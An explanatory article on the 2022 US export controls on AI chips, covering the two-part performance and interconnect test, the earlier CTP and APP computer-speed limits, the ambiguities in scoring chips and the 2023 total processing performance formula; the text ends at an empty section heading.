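# The 2022 US limits on chip performance and interconnect, and the later thresholds on AI training compute

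## The October 2022 rule and the terms needed to read it

In October 2022 the United States began to require a licence for exporting to China any chip that reached two limits at once, one on how fast the chip computes and one on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Companies bought chips of this kind by the thousand to train large artificial intelligence (AI) models, and no earlier US export control had singled them out in this way. Because the rule covered only chips that reached both limits, a manufacturer could take a chip outside it by lowering just one figure. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, was selling such chips in China within months, and the government replaced the test a year after introducing it. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have since based legal obligations on a different number, the total of arithmetic operations used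 to train a model (its training compute). The history of the chip limits is relevant to how well a threshold of that kind keeps working.

### Export controls, licences and the control list

An export control requires a seller to get government permission before selling a product abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on commercial goods, including those with both civilian and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations. These regulations centre on the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technical knowledge. Each entry has a code, a technical description and one or more reasons for control, which determine the countries for which an exporter needs a licence. An exporter can usually ship a product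 that falls short of the description freely, unless other rules restrict the buyer or the use. The October 2022 rule added entry 3A090 for advanced computing chips and entry 4A090 for the computers and circuit boards that contain them.

A licence application's chance of approval depends on the review policy for the entry. For most applications to send 3A090 chips to China, BIS adopted a presumption of denial, which means officials refuse the licence unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it. Thea Kendler, the BIS official in charge of export administration, explained the policy at a public briefing a few days after the rule came out. According to *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022), officials would weigh applications case by case for facilities in China that belong to US or allied companies. For everyone else they would presume denial,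 while considering the risk that the goods would reach a military user and whether the buyer could get the same thing from another country. The licensing requirement worked as a ban for Nvidia, whose chief financial officer said sixteen months after the rule that the government had granted the company no licence to ship restricted products to China (Fortune, 2024).

### Why training takes many linked chips

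Training a large model means adjusting billions of numerical settings, called parameters, in small steps until the model's predictions improve. Almost all of the work is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers. Training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 of these operations. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of that time, performs at most 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (numbers written with sixteen binary digits), so a single A100 at full speed would have needed about 32 years. A thousand of them, each at half its peak speed, could finish in a little over three weeks.

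Those thousand chips have to exchange data throughout training. Usually, each chip processes a different portion of the training text and calculates how the parameters should change, and then all the chips combine their results before the next step can begin. This happens many thousands of times in one training run. The chips also exchange data because a large model doesn't fit on one of them. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each take up 350 gigabytes, and an A100 has 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory. Developers therefore divide the model among chips, which pass partial results to one another during every step. A chip waiting for data does no arithmetic, so slow links can lengthen a training run even when every chip is fast. Engineers can hide part of this delay by having the chips compute while the data travels.

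### The letters of August 2022

BIS first acted by private notice. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the A100 and its upcoming successor, the H100, to China (including Hong Kong) and Russia. Export lawyers call such a notice an "is-informed" letter. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) traced these letters to a section of the regulations that lets BIS require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk of military use in certain countries, and noted that BIS rarely uses this power. A letter takes effect at once and needs no published rule, but it binds only the company that receives it. One questioner at Kendler's briefing pointed out that computer manufacturers, who build the same chips into servers, had received no letters.

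On 31 August, Nvidia disclosed the notice to investors in a filing that Mejia (2022) quoted at length in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*. The license requirement covered the A100, the H100, systems built around them, and any future Nvidia chip that met or exceeded thresholds for both peak performance and chip-to-chip data transfer. Nvidia described the thresholds as "roughly equivalent to the A100". The two-part test therefore applied to Nvidia six weeks before it appeared in a public rule.

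The limits that BIS later published closely fit Nvidia's description. Kendler described them in plain terms as 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 gigabytes per second of transfer to other chips. The A100's advertised figures are 312 trillion and 600 gigabytes, so it exceeded the first limit by four per cent and barely met the second. A small cut to either figure would have put the chip outside the limits.

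There is less evidence about AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. In its report for the quarter that ended in September 2022, AMD wrote that new BIS requirements prevented it from shipping two chips, the MI250 and MI250X, to China and Russia without a licence. That statement mentions no threshold, so it does not confirm that AMD's letter contained the same test.

Fortune (2022) reported that Nvidia had warned it could lose up to $400 million in sales and had no assurance of receiving any licences. Kendler declined to comment on the BIS letters, but BIS's press release on the rule, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), mentions "company-specific restrictions" in recent months on chips essential for highly capable AI.

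### The rule of 7 October and BIS's reasons for it

BIS released the rule on 7 October 2022, and the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it on 13 October. The chip controls took effect on 21 October. BIS used an exemption for military and foreign affairs to skip the usual public comment period before a rule takes effect, and accepted comments afterwards, until 12 December. It asked, among other things, whether the controls on chips should be broader or different in scope. The test was therefore provisional from the start, and BIS invited changes to it before any redesigned chip was on the market.

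In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified the controls by what it said China was doing with advanced chips and supercomputers. Its first concern was their use in calculations for designing and testing nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other missile systems. It also cited their use in making military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and in autonomous systems for tasks such as radar, jamming and signals intelligence. Finally, it cited the surveillance of citizens with AI tools that process huge amounts of data.

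The most specific evidence in the preamble is about supercomputers and predates the AI boom. BIS repeated a 2015 finding that China's National University of Defense Technology had used American processors and boards in two Tianhe supercomputers, which US officials believed were being used for nuclear explosive work. For AI, the preamble lists types of use but gives no comparable case.

Kendler gave AI a more central place. She said China's work on it "clearly illustrates" the concerns behind the rule, borrowed a national commission's description of AI as "the quintessential 'dual-use' technology", and added disinformation to the list of dangers. She also tied the rule to a change of policy that Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had announced in September. The US would now try to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies, where it had previously aimed to stay a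 certain distance ahead of competitors. That aim goes well beyond denying chips to particular weapons programmes, which helps explain why BIS controlled the chip itself and did not rely on controls on the user.

The other part of the explanation is a Chinese policy called military-civil fusion, which seeks to remove the barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces. When BIS explained the limits on American help to Chinese chip factories, it argued that this policy makes it hard for exporters to tell which goods will end up in a restricted use. The same difficulty arises with chips in data centres. A seller can check a chip's specifications on a data sheet, but even an honest seller may not know how the chip will eventually be used.

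The legal test, however, does not mention AI. When someone at the briefing asked what parameters of AI BIS had considered, Kendler replied that the controls rested on the technical parameters of the chip and were "not tied to a definition of Artificial Intelligence". BIS thus avoided a definition that lawyers could have argued over for years. But it had to use two hardware figures as a proxy for the capability that worried it, and chipmakers determine both figures when they design a chip.

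### Scope, and the reach to foreign-made chips

The new control applied to exports to China and to transfers within it. Hong Kong counted as China, but Macau did not. The same chips also needed a licence for Iran, Syria and North Korea under a separate, older ground of control, anti-terrorism. For those three countries BIS also set far lower thresholds of 8 trillion operations per second and 150 gigabytes per second of transfer, and a chip that reached either one needed a licence, whereas the China control applied only to chips that met both of its thresholds.

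BIS thus had an either-or test in the same document but chose not to use it for China, probably because it wanted to keep the control narrow. Kendler said that BIS had confined the measures to items of greatest concern to limit harm to commerce, and that they applied only to "the most advanced chips and supercomputers that exist today". Even at the high limits, an either-or test would have covered graphics cards that compute quickly but have slow links, and networking chips that move a lot of data but compute very little. The two-part test excluded such products, but it also excluded AI chips with just one figure reduced below its limit.

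A control on exports from the United States alone would have missed most of the trade, because Nvidia and AMD design their chips in California and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them. BIS dealt with this through a foreign direct product rule, a provision that extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. The version for advanced computing works in two stages:

1. The product must meet the 3A090 or 4A090 limits, and it must be the direct product of specified US software or technology, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is.
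2. The exporter must know that the product is going to China, or into a part or computer bound for China.

Chip designers and advanced factories almost everywhere depend on American design software and tools, so few chips at this level fall outside the first stage. BIS also closed off the option for a Chinese company to design a chip at home and have a foreign factory make it. A company that used certain American software to create such a design can need a US licence to send it out of China. BIS cited past cases in which chips from Chinese designers had gone to China's military.

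The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that the rule would bring 1,700 additional licence applications a year, 1,600 of them because of the chip controls. Since these applications faced a presumption of denial, the estimate does not show how many chips would be exported. To limit disruption, BIS let companies from outside China and other countries of concern keep assembling and testing the restricted chips in China until 7 April 2023, if the finished goods went to customers elsewhere.

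In the same rule, BIS also restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers and tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on its blacklist, the Entity List. It put controls on chipmaking equipment and on American help to Chinese factories that make advanced logic and memory chips.

### Timeline from August 2022

- **26 August 2022:** The US government informs Nvidia that it needs a licence to send the A100 and H100 to China and Russia.
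- **7 October 2022:** BIS releases the rule. The chip controls start on 21 October.
- **Spring 2023:** Nvidia is selling the A800 and H800 in China, chips with transfer rates below the 2022 limit.
- **17 October 2023:** BIS releases a second rule, which drops the transfer-rate condition and rewrites the performance test.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order with a reporting duty for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.
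- **April 2025:** The government requires a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2023 rule.
- **August 2025:** Duties begin under the European Union's AI Act for developers of general-purpose models, with extra ones above 10^25 operations. In the same month President Trump offers to allow AI chip sales to China in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds, an offer that Gordon (2025) called unprecedented.
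- **January 2026:** BIS replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China, up to about the level of Nvidia's H200.

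## Earlier export limits on computer speed

US export law had set limits based on computer speed for three decades before the October 2022 rule. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. From August 1991 exporters rated computers with a formula called composite theoretical performance (CTP). In April 2006 BIS replaced it with adjusted peak performance (APP), which is still in force. With both formulas, an exporter calculates a score from the machine's specifications and compares it with a published limit, much as under 3A090. The government had to raise the CTP limit repeatedly because ordinary computers kept reaching it and buyers could link several permitted machines into a faster one.

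### Composite theoretical performance

CTP came in units of one million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An exporter calculated it in three steps:

1. For each arithmetic unit in the computer, find R, the most operations it can complete per second, in millions.
2. Multiply R by a factor for the length of the numbers, L = 1/3 + (length in bits)/96. This factor is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit numbers and 1/2 for 16-bit numbers. The product is the unit's theoretical performance, TP.
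3. Add up the units that work at the same time, counting the fastest in full and the others at a reduced weight C: CTP = TP₁ + C₂TP₂ + … + CₙTPₙ. For units that share a memory, C is 0.75.

A processor might have four arithmetic units, each completing 800 million operations per second on 32-bit numbers. One unit scores 800 × 2/3, or about 533 MTOPS. The whole processor scores 533 + 3 × 0.75 × 533, or about 1,730 MTOPS.

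When processors had separate memories, the weight depended on the number of processors and the speed of their links. It dropped to 0.30 for each processor beyond the 256th, and dropped further if a processor's links carried less than 20 megabytes per second in total. Link speed therefore affected the score from the start, but only by lowering it when connections were slow.

Under the factor for number length, a unit that performed two 32-bit operations in place of one 64-bit operation scored a third higher, although the simulations that worried export officials mostly needed 64-bit precision. This became a problem by the 2000s, when cheap processors had multimedia instructions that handled several short numbers at once. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), counting those instructions overstated the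 machines' capacity for scientific work by as much as a factor of two.

### A thousandfold rise in ten years

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traced the limits through the 1990s. The figures from 1996 onwards are for "Tier 3", a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia and India. Exporters could ship computers below the limit to civilian buyers there without an individual licence.

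| Date of announcement or rule | Limit (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 times |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

Over the ten years the limit rose about 970-fold, close to doubling every year. Until August 2000, military buyers in Tier 3 faced a lower limit, which started at 2,000 MTOPS in 1996. Raising the limits reduced the number of computer export licences the government issued, from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997.

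The August 2000 increase shows how officials chose the limit. The fastest mass-market processor at the time scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers told the government that a 6,100 MTOPS processor would arrive that autumn, that a computer with four of them would score about 24,000, and that an eight-processor machine scoring 26,000 would be widely available early in 2001. The White House set the limit at 28,000, slightly above the speed of the computers it expected companies to be selling in bulk soon.

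The forecasts were soon outdated. The 2002 increase reportedly followed the arrival of Intel's Itanium, a single chip that scored 6,500 MTOPS, almost the 1996 limit for a whole computer. McLoughlin and Fergusson reported that new desktop computers ranged from 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS by 2004.

### The lowest level at which control is practicable

The 1996 limits drew on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. Its central idea was that a government can no longer control exports of computers below a certain performance level at a reasonable cost, and that this level rises as technology spreads. A limit set below that level burdens sellers, while buyers can still get the computers.

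Six factors determined the performance level below which computers could not be controlled: a computer's power, how easily its owner could upgrade it, its physical size, the number sold, whether the manufacturer sold it directly or through resellers, and the price of a basic model. A room-sized machine with a few dozen known owners is easier to track than a cabinet that dealers sell by the thousand. The researchers argued that a model became uncontrollable after about two years of open sale, because owners would by then be replacing it and the manufacturer might not know where the old machines went. They concluded that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control in 1995 and that 7,000 MTOPS machines would be by 1997.

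The value of a limit also depends on what people can do with the computers above it. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), a follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, set out three conditions for an effective policy: some problems of great importance to national security must need high-performance computers, some countries of concern must be able to work on those problems, and the computers must have features that make control possible. In 1995 the researchers had found many US military applications at about 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 or above. That left a small gap in performance between the computers the government could not control and those it most wanted to control.

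The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office, criticized the 1995 study in *Export Controls* (1998). GAO said the study gave no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and did not estimate what controlling them would cost. The study's thresholds were vague, since the number of units at which tracking became difficult could be 200 or several thousand. It also did not assess what countries of concern could do with the computers, though this was part of its assignment. Officials could not explain why they had set the limit for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the level the study called uncontrollable.

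GAO added that Tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. This weakens the case for raising the limits but does not refute the Stanford argument, which was mainly about American machines reaching restricted buyers through resale. In at least one serious case, 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid $8.5 million.

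An Energy Department study finished in June 1998 complicated the arguments of both sides. The department judged that high-performance computers could help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on testing. It also thought India and Pakistan might make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS now that they had data from their own nuclear tests. If the Stanford researchers were right that computers in that range were already impossible to control, export limits could not prevent some of the dangerous uses.

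### Linking permitted machines

Even a well-chosen limit applied only to individual machines. By the 1990s researchers were joining workstations and personal computers into clusters that worked on different parts of a calculation at the same time. A congressional committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that Chinese buyers were doing this with less powerful American machines. A year earlier, GAO had asked US agencies for evidence that countries of concern had secretly raised the speed of exported computers above the limits, and had received none.

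GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) nevertheless called the system "ineffective". Clusters built from readily available components had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit announced that August. One Indian facility on the US blacklist was advertising its own cluster design. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security".

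Clusters were an imperfect substitute for a supercomputer. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that people worldwide had the skill to build a cluster, but that running one was harder. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data by hand. The 70,000 figure is therefore a better measure of how much arithmetic capacity a buyer could assemble than of how much useful work the buyer would get from it.

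CTP was also becoming less useful as a measure. In 1997, a group of officials, academics and industry representatives had found that a delivered system's performance could differ from its CTP score by a factor of two. CTP left out factors such as the time a processor spends fetching data from memory. A Commerce Department advisory committee examined three alternatives, but GAO reported that none would solve the problem of clusters.

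### Adjusted peak performance

The United States and Japan proposed APP in 2005. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, adopted it that December, and BIS put it into US law the following April. APP counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more. Its unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion such operations per second after an adjustment for the type of processor:

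APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is each processor's peak 64-bit speed in trillions of operations per second. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other processor. BIS chose these weights because vector machines achieved a much larger share of their peak speed on the applications BIS cared about. A processor that cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic scores zero.

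The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) uses the AMD Opteron, a common server processor, as an example. At 2.6 billion cycles per second and two operations per cycle, it performs 0.0052 trillion operations per second. Multiplying by a weighting factor of 0.3 gives 0.00156 weighted teraflops (WT). The Cray XT3, a supercomputer, connected Opterons through a network of Cray's own design, so the exporter had to add up the performance of all its processors. With 1,024 processors, the total was 1.6 WT, more than twice the new limit of 0.75 WT.

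The same 1,024 processors in 256 ordinary servers, linked by Ethernet, scored only 0.00624 WT. BIS did not require exporters to add up the performance of machines connected by standard networks. It rated such a cluster by its fastest server, so the cluster could grow to any size without approaching the limit.

BIS explained that the 0.75 WT limit took account of the Chinese clusters already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. Officials had concluded that they could no longer control collections of standard machines, only specially built ones, so they wrote a formula that separated the two. BIS thereby accepted much of the Stanford researchers' argument, but it did not solve the problem GAO had described. That problem returned in another form in 2023, when BIS acted against the linking of many smaller AI chips.

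### The old measure beside the new one

APP stayed on the control list when BIS added 3A090 in 2022. By then, the APP limit for computers in entry 4A003 had risen to 29 WT. Nvidia's A100 would not have reached it. The chip's highest advertised speed on 64-bit numbers is 19.5 trillion operations per second, which is 17.6 WT even at the higher weight of 0.9. The A100 is 16 times as fast on 16-bit numbers, which are precise enough for much of AI training, but APP does not count that additional speed.

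One commenter on the 2022 rule complained about having two measures. In Topic 19 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the commenter noted that 4A003 had a limit of 29 WT, "soon to be 70 WT", while the new entries set theirs in different units. Exporters had no guidance on which limit applied to a licence application for China. The commenter also described the limits as an order of magnitude apart.

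The gap is much smaller for 64-bit arithmetic. A chip would need to perform 75 trillion 64-bit operations per second to reach the 2022 performance limit, and it would score 22.5 WT at the 0.3 weight. The measures diverge when most of a chip's speed comes from operations on shorter numbers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replied that the two limits cover different things. APP rates the combined performance of a computer's chips, while 3A090 and 4A090 depend on the performance of a single chip. But BIS accepted that one product could exceed both limits. The 2022 rule had covered such products through a general provision for items in other entries that met the new thresholds. In 2023 BIS added paragraph 4A003.z, which lists such computers directly. APP is still in use. In April 2026 AMD was publishing APP scores for its server processors, in weighted teraflops.

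BIS had rated individual chips and limited link speeds before the 2022 test. A Bureau of Export Administration (2002) rule, issued under BIS's former name, refers to controls on microprocessors that scored 6,500 MTOPS or more. The Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) covered equipment for connecting computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second. For countries under anti-terrorism controls, it also covered certain circuit boards whose channels to other processors carried more than 40 megabytes per second in total.

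In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for the first time combined a new measure of processing performance with a second condition, that the same chip have a high rate of data transfer. It measured processing by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers, so fast 16-bit arithmetic counted in full proportion to its length. In 2006 BIS had reported that experts suggested building link speed into the performance formula. It rejected that idea and the other alternatives because they were hard to define or required manufacturers to disclose even more confidential data than composite theoretical performance (CTP) did.

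## How the rule measured a chip's processing performance

BIS set the 2022 performance limit at 4,800 bits × TOPS, a unit new to the control list. A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS) multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An exporter could calculate the score of a standard AI chip from its data sheet in a few minutes. But the wording allowed several ways of counting, and BIS replaced it with a tighter formula a year later.

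### From the data sheet to the score

Entry 3A090 had four paragraphs on processing performance, a.1 to a.4. Paragraph a.1 covered digital processors that execute machine instructions, including the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most AI training. In technical notes to the entry, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained how to score such a chip:

1. Find the highest rate the chip could theoretically reach with all its processing elements working at once. The exporter assumes that this is the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure.
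2. If the chip has separate rates for dense and sparse matrices, use the dense one.
3. Multiply the rate by the bit length of the operation, which is the longest bit length of any of its inputs or outputs.
4. Do the same for every number format the chip supports, and keep the highest result.
5. Count all the processor units on the chip together.

The choice between dense and sparse rates made a twofold difference to the score of Nvidia's A100. If a developer sets half the numbers in a matrix (a grid of numbers) to zero in a regular pattern, the A100 can skip the zeros. Nvidia's data sheet therefore lists two rates for 16-bit numbers, 312 TOPS for dense matrices and 624 for sparse ones. The sparse rate would have given the A100 a score of 9,984, about twice the limit.

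The dense rate is also closer to what users get. Slides from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2021), a US government supercomputing centre, list a gain from sparsity of up to two times, but show a gain of only 1.5 times when an A100 ran BERT Large, a language model, using 8-bit numbers. The comparison is inexact because the chip processed inputs in batches of 256 without sparsity and 49 with it.

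### Why bit length is in the formula

A chip can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers. The A100's rate doubles when the length is halved from 16 bits to 8, and doubles again at 4 bits. Whether a chip exceeded a limit in plain TOPS would therefore have depended on the length of the numbers used. A limit of 300 TOPS would have covered a chip that reached 300 on 8-bit numbers but only 150 on 16-bit numbers, along with chips twice as fast.

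Multiplying by bit length removes most of this difference. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with either 600 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 TOPS at 16 bits. The A100 follows this pattern closely. The rates below come from its data sheet, except for the 1-bit rate, which Nvidia gave in a presentation on the chip's design.

| Format on the A100 | Dense rate (TOPS) | Bits | Bits × TOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
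| 64-bit floating point | 19.5 | 64 | 1,248 |
| 32-bit floating point | 19.5 | 32 | 624 |
| 16-bit floating point | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
| 8-bit integer | 624 | 8 | 4,992 |
| 4-bit integer | 1,248 | 4 | 4,992 |
| 1-bit (binary) | 4,992 | 1 | 4,992 |

The scores at 32 and 64 bits are much lower because Nvidia built the A100's specialised matrix circuits, called Tensor Cores, mainly for numbers with fewer bits. An exporter uses only the highest score, so the lower ones don't affect the chip's final score.

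Chips with equal scores could differ in how useful they were for training. When BIS wrote the rule, developers mostly trained large models with 16-bit arithmetic and used 8-bit arithmetic to run finished models. A chip that handled only 8-bit numbers at 600 TOPS would have scored the same as one with 300 TOPS at 16 bits, but it would have been a poor choice for training.

### Three generations of Nvidia chips

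The 4,800 limit fell between two generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips. The V100, introduced in 2017, performs 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

| Chip | Year introduced | 16-bit rate (TOPS) | Bits × TOPS | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 2,000 | 42% |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 4,992 | 104% |
| H100 | 2022 | about 989 | about 15,824 | 330% |

Nvidia could have brought the A100 below the performance limit of 4,800 by lowering its top clock speed by 4 per cent or disabling one in 25 of its arithmetic units, and buyers would hardly have noticed. The H100 would have had to lose about 70 per cent of its speed, so a manufacturer that wanted to sell something close to an H100 in China had a strong reason to reduce the transfer rate instead.

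### Analogue and in-memory chips

Some experimental AI chips don't fit this calculation. An analogue chip represents numbers as voltages or currents, which have no bit length. An in-memory chip does arithmetic inside the memory cells that hold a model's parameters, which saves the time and energy of moving those parameters to a processor. BIS wrote paragraphs a.2 to a.4 to cover such designs before they became competitive.

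In these paragraphs, a "primitive computational unit" is a circuit that takes one or more inputs, may hold adjustable weights, and produces one or more outputs. BIS's examples include artificial neurons, circuits that compute with light, and memristors (components whose electrical resistance can store a value). For digital units, a.2 multiplies the rate by the bit length, as a.1 does, but excludes any unit already counted under a.1. For analogue units, and for those whose signals or memory cells take more than two levels, a.3 replaces the bit length with a fixed factor of 8, so a chip built from them reaches the limit at 600 TOPS.

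Paragraph a.4 requires the results to be added together. A chip with digital processors that score 3,000 and analogue circuits that score 2,000 would exceed the limit of 4,800, although neither part would alone. Without this paragraph, a designer could have kept each score below the limit by dividing the work between two types of circuit.

BIS also specified that a primitive computational unit performs 2N − 1 operations each time it updates an output based on N inputs. The formula matches an artificial neuron, which multiplies each of N inputs by a weight and adds up the results. That takes N multiplications and N − 1 additions.

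However, BIS told exporters to count each stored weight as an input too. A neuron that combines 256 signals with 256 weights then has an N of 512 and performs 1,023 operations under the rule. It actually does 511, made up of 256 multiplications and 255 additions. Read literally, the note roughly doubled the score of such a chip, so an analogue design could reach the limit at about 300 TOPS by the usual count. Exporters were also supposed to use the highest performance the manufacturer claimed, which would normally be based on the usual count. The notes didn't explain which of the two figures to use.

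### The undefined operation

The same uncertainty affected ordinary digital chips. BIS listed kinds of operation that counted, including integer and floating-point arithmetic, "bit-manipulation operations" and bitwise operations, but did not define an operation. It counted matrix and vector operations as the individual calculations that make them up. One commenter pointed out that bit manipulation could include almost any data processing, and asked how to classify parts for routers and switches, which direct network traffic. BIS replied that it had not meant the controls to apply to telecommunications equipment.

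AI chips mostly perform a step called multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Data sheets usually count this as two operations, but someone could reasonably count it as one.

Bit length was just as unclear. When an A100 multiplies 16-bit numbers, it usually keeps the running total in 32 bits to limit rounding errors. Since BIS defined bit length as the longest of any input or output, a literal reader would multiply TOPS by 32 instead of 16. The total is also 32 bits for 8-bit numbers, so the same reading would quadruple the score. BIS's example of 600 TOPS at 8 bits makes sense for a chip like the A100 only if the running total does not count toward bit length.

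It was also unclear which circuits to add together. Besides its Tensor Cores, the A100 has general-purpose arithmetic units that can perform 78 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to a technical article by Nvidia. The rule called for the rate with all processing elements working simultaneously, but Nvidia lists the two rates separately. Depending on these choices, the A100's score varies widely:

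| Way of counting | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-accumulate as one operation | 156 × 16 | 2,496 |
| Data-sheet rate and input length | 312 × 16 | 4,992 |
| General-purpose units added | (312 + 78) × 16 | 6,240 |
| 16-bit inputs, length of the 32-bit total | 312 × 32 | 9,984 |
| 8-bit inputs, length of the 32-bit total | 624 × 32 | 19,968 |

Only the lowest of these scores would have put the A100 below the limit, and Nvidia could not have used it because its published rate already counted each multiply-accumulate as two operations. The ambiguity was a bigger problem for companies whose chips scored closer to 4,800 under the usual method, or whose data sheets followed other conventions. For example, a company that counted each multiply-accumulate as one operation could have advertised half the rate for identical hardware.

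In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summarised the complaints and largely accepted them. One commenter called the performance calculations unclear and asked for a formula, and BIS agreed (Topic 23). Another wrote that the 2022 rule did not define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition (Topic 24). BIS replied that "there is ambiguity in the TOPS calculation". Elsewhere in the 2023 rule, it acknowledged that its technical notes had not been adequate for consistent interpretation.

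Topic 22 concerned programmable chips, whose buyers configure the circuits after purchase. Such a chip has no fixed performance when it leaves the factory, so its score depends on what an exporter assumes the buyer will build. The commenter asked for guidance, perhaps in a practical manual. BIS considered publishing a manual, as it had for computer speeds in 2006, but decided to simplify the text of 3A090 instead.

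### Total processing performance

The new measure, which BIS developed with a technical advisory committee, is called total processing performance (TPP). For each processing unit on a chip, the formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 follows the data-sheet convention of counting each step as two operations. Bit length now means the length of the longest input to the multiplication, so the length of the running total no longer matters. The exporter adds up the results for all units on the chip.

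The A100 performs 156 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992, the same as its score under the most natural reading of the old rule. The H100's score is also unchanged, at about 15,824. BIS kept 4,800 as the main limit but extended the control to some chips with lower TPP, based partly on their performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area.

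Total processing performance (TPP) removes the ambiguity about what to count by always treating a multiply-accumulate as two operations and excluding the moving or rearranging of bits. That exclusion also addresses much of the concern about network equipment. BIS kept the instructions to use peak rates, dense matrices and whichever format gives the highest score.

The 2023 notes left some problems unresolved. They list programmable chips among the products covered but give no special method for scoring them, although BIS told the commenter that its rewrite had dealt with the issue. Exporters must also add up all of a chip's processing units, but the notes don't specify whether the total should include an A100's general-purpose units when its Tensor Cores are running at full speed.

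The 2023 entry dropped the separate paragraphs for analogue and in-memory designs, along with the 2N − 1 count. It covers chips with "one or more digital processing units", so a digital in-memory chip can still fall under it, but a purely analogue one apparently cannot. BIS gave up some coverage of future designs in return for a simpler calculation. It changed paragraph 3A090.a again in January 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

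### Peak speed and useful speed

The clearer formula did not make the score a better guide to how quickly a chip trains a model, because both bits × TOPS and TPP use peak rates. Nvidia calculates these rates at the boost clock, the highest speed a chip reaches when power and temperature allow. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so two chips with the same score can take different amounts of time to train the same model. The 2006 formula, adjusted peak performance, uses processor weights to correct roughly for such differences, but BIS put no similar correction in 3A090.

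Peak rates suit a legal test because exporters and officials can check them without running the chip, and they don't change when programmers write better software. Benchmark results do change, so a software update could turn a chip that was legal to export into a restricted one. Manufacturers could also hold back software improvements to keep a benchmark score low. The drawback of peak rates is that they measure what a chip could do under ideal conditions.

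The score also leaves out how fast a chip reads its own memory. The two versions of the A100 have the same arithmetic rates and the same score, but the 80-gigabyte version reads up to 2,039 gigabytes per second, 31 per cent more than the 40-gigabyte version's 1,555. The other half of the 2022 test also left out memory speed, because BIS excluded traffic to volatile memory, the working memory a chip uses while it runs.

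How much memory speed matters depends on the task. The 40-gigabyte A100 has to perform about 200 operations for every byte it reads from memory to keep its Tensor Cores fully busy with 16-bit numbers. Multiplying large matrices, the main work in training, can reach that ratio because the chip uses each number many times. When a finished model writes text for a single user, the chip reads every parameter to produce each word or part of a word, and performs only about one operation per byte. The arithmetic units are then mostly idle, so memory speed determines how fast the text appears. The 2022 score was therefore a better guide to a chip's performance in training than in this kind of use.

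### Fixed limits and the 8 TOPS tier

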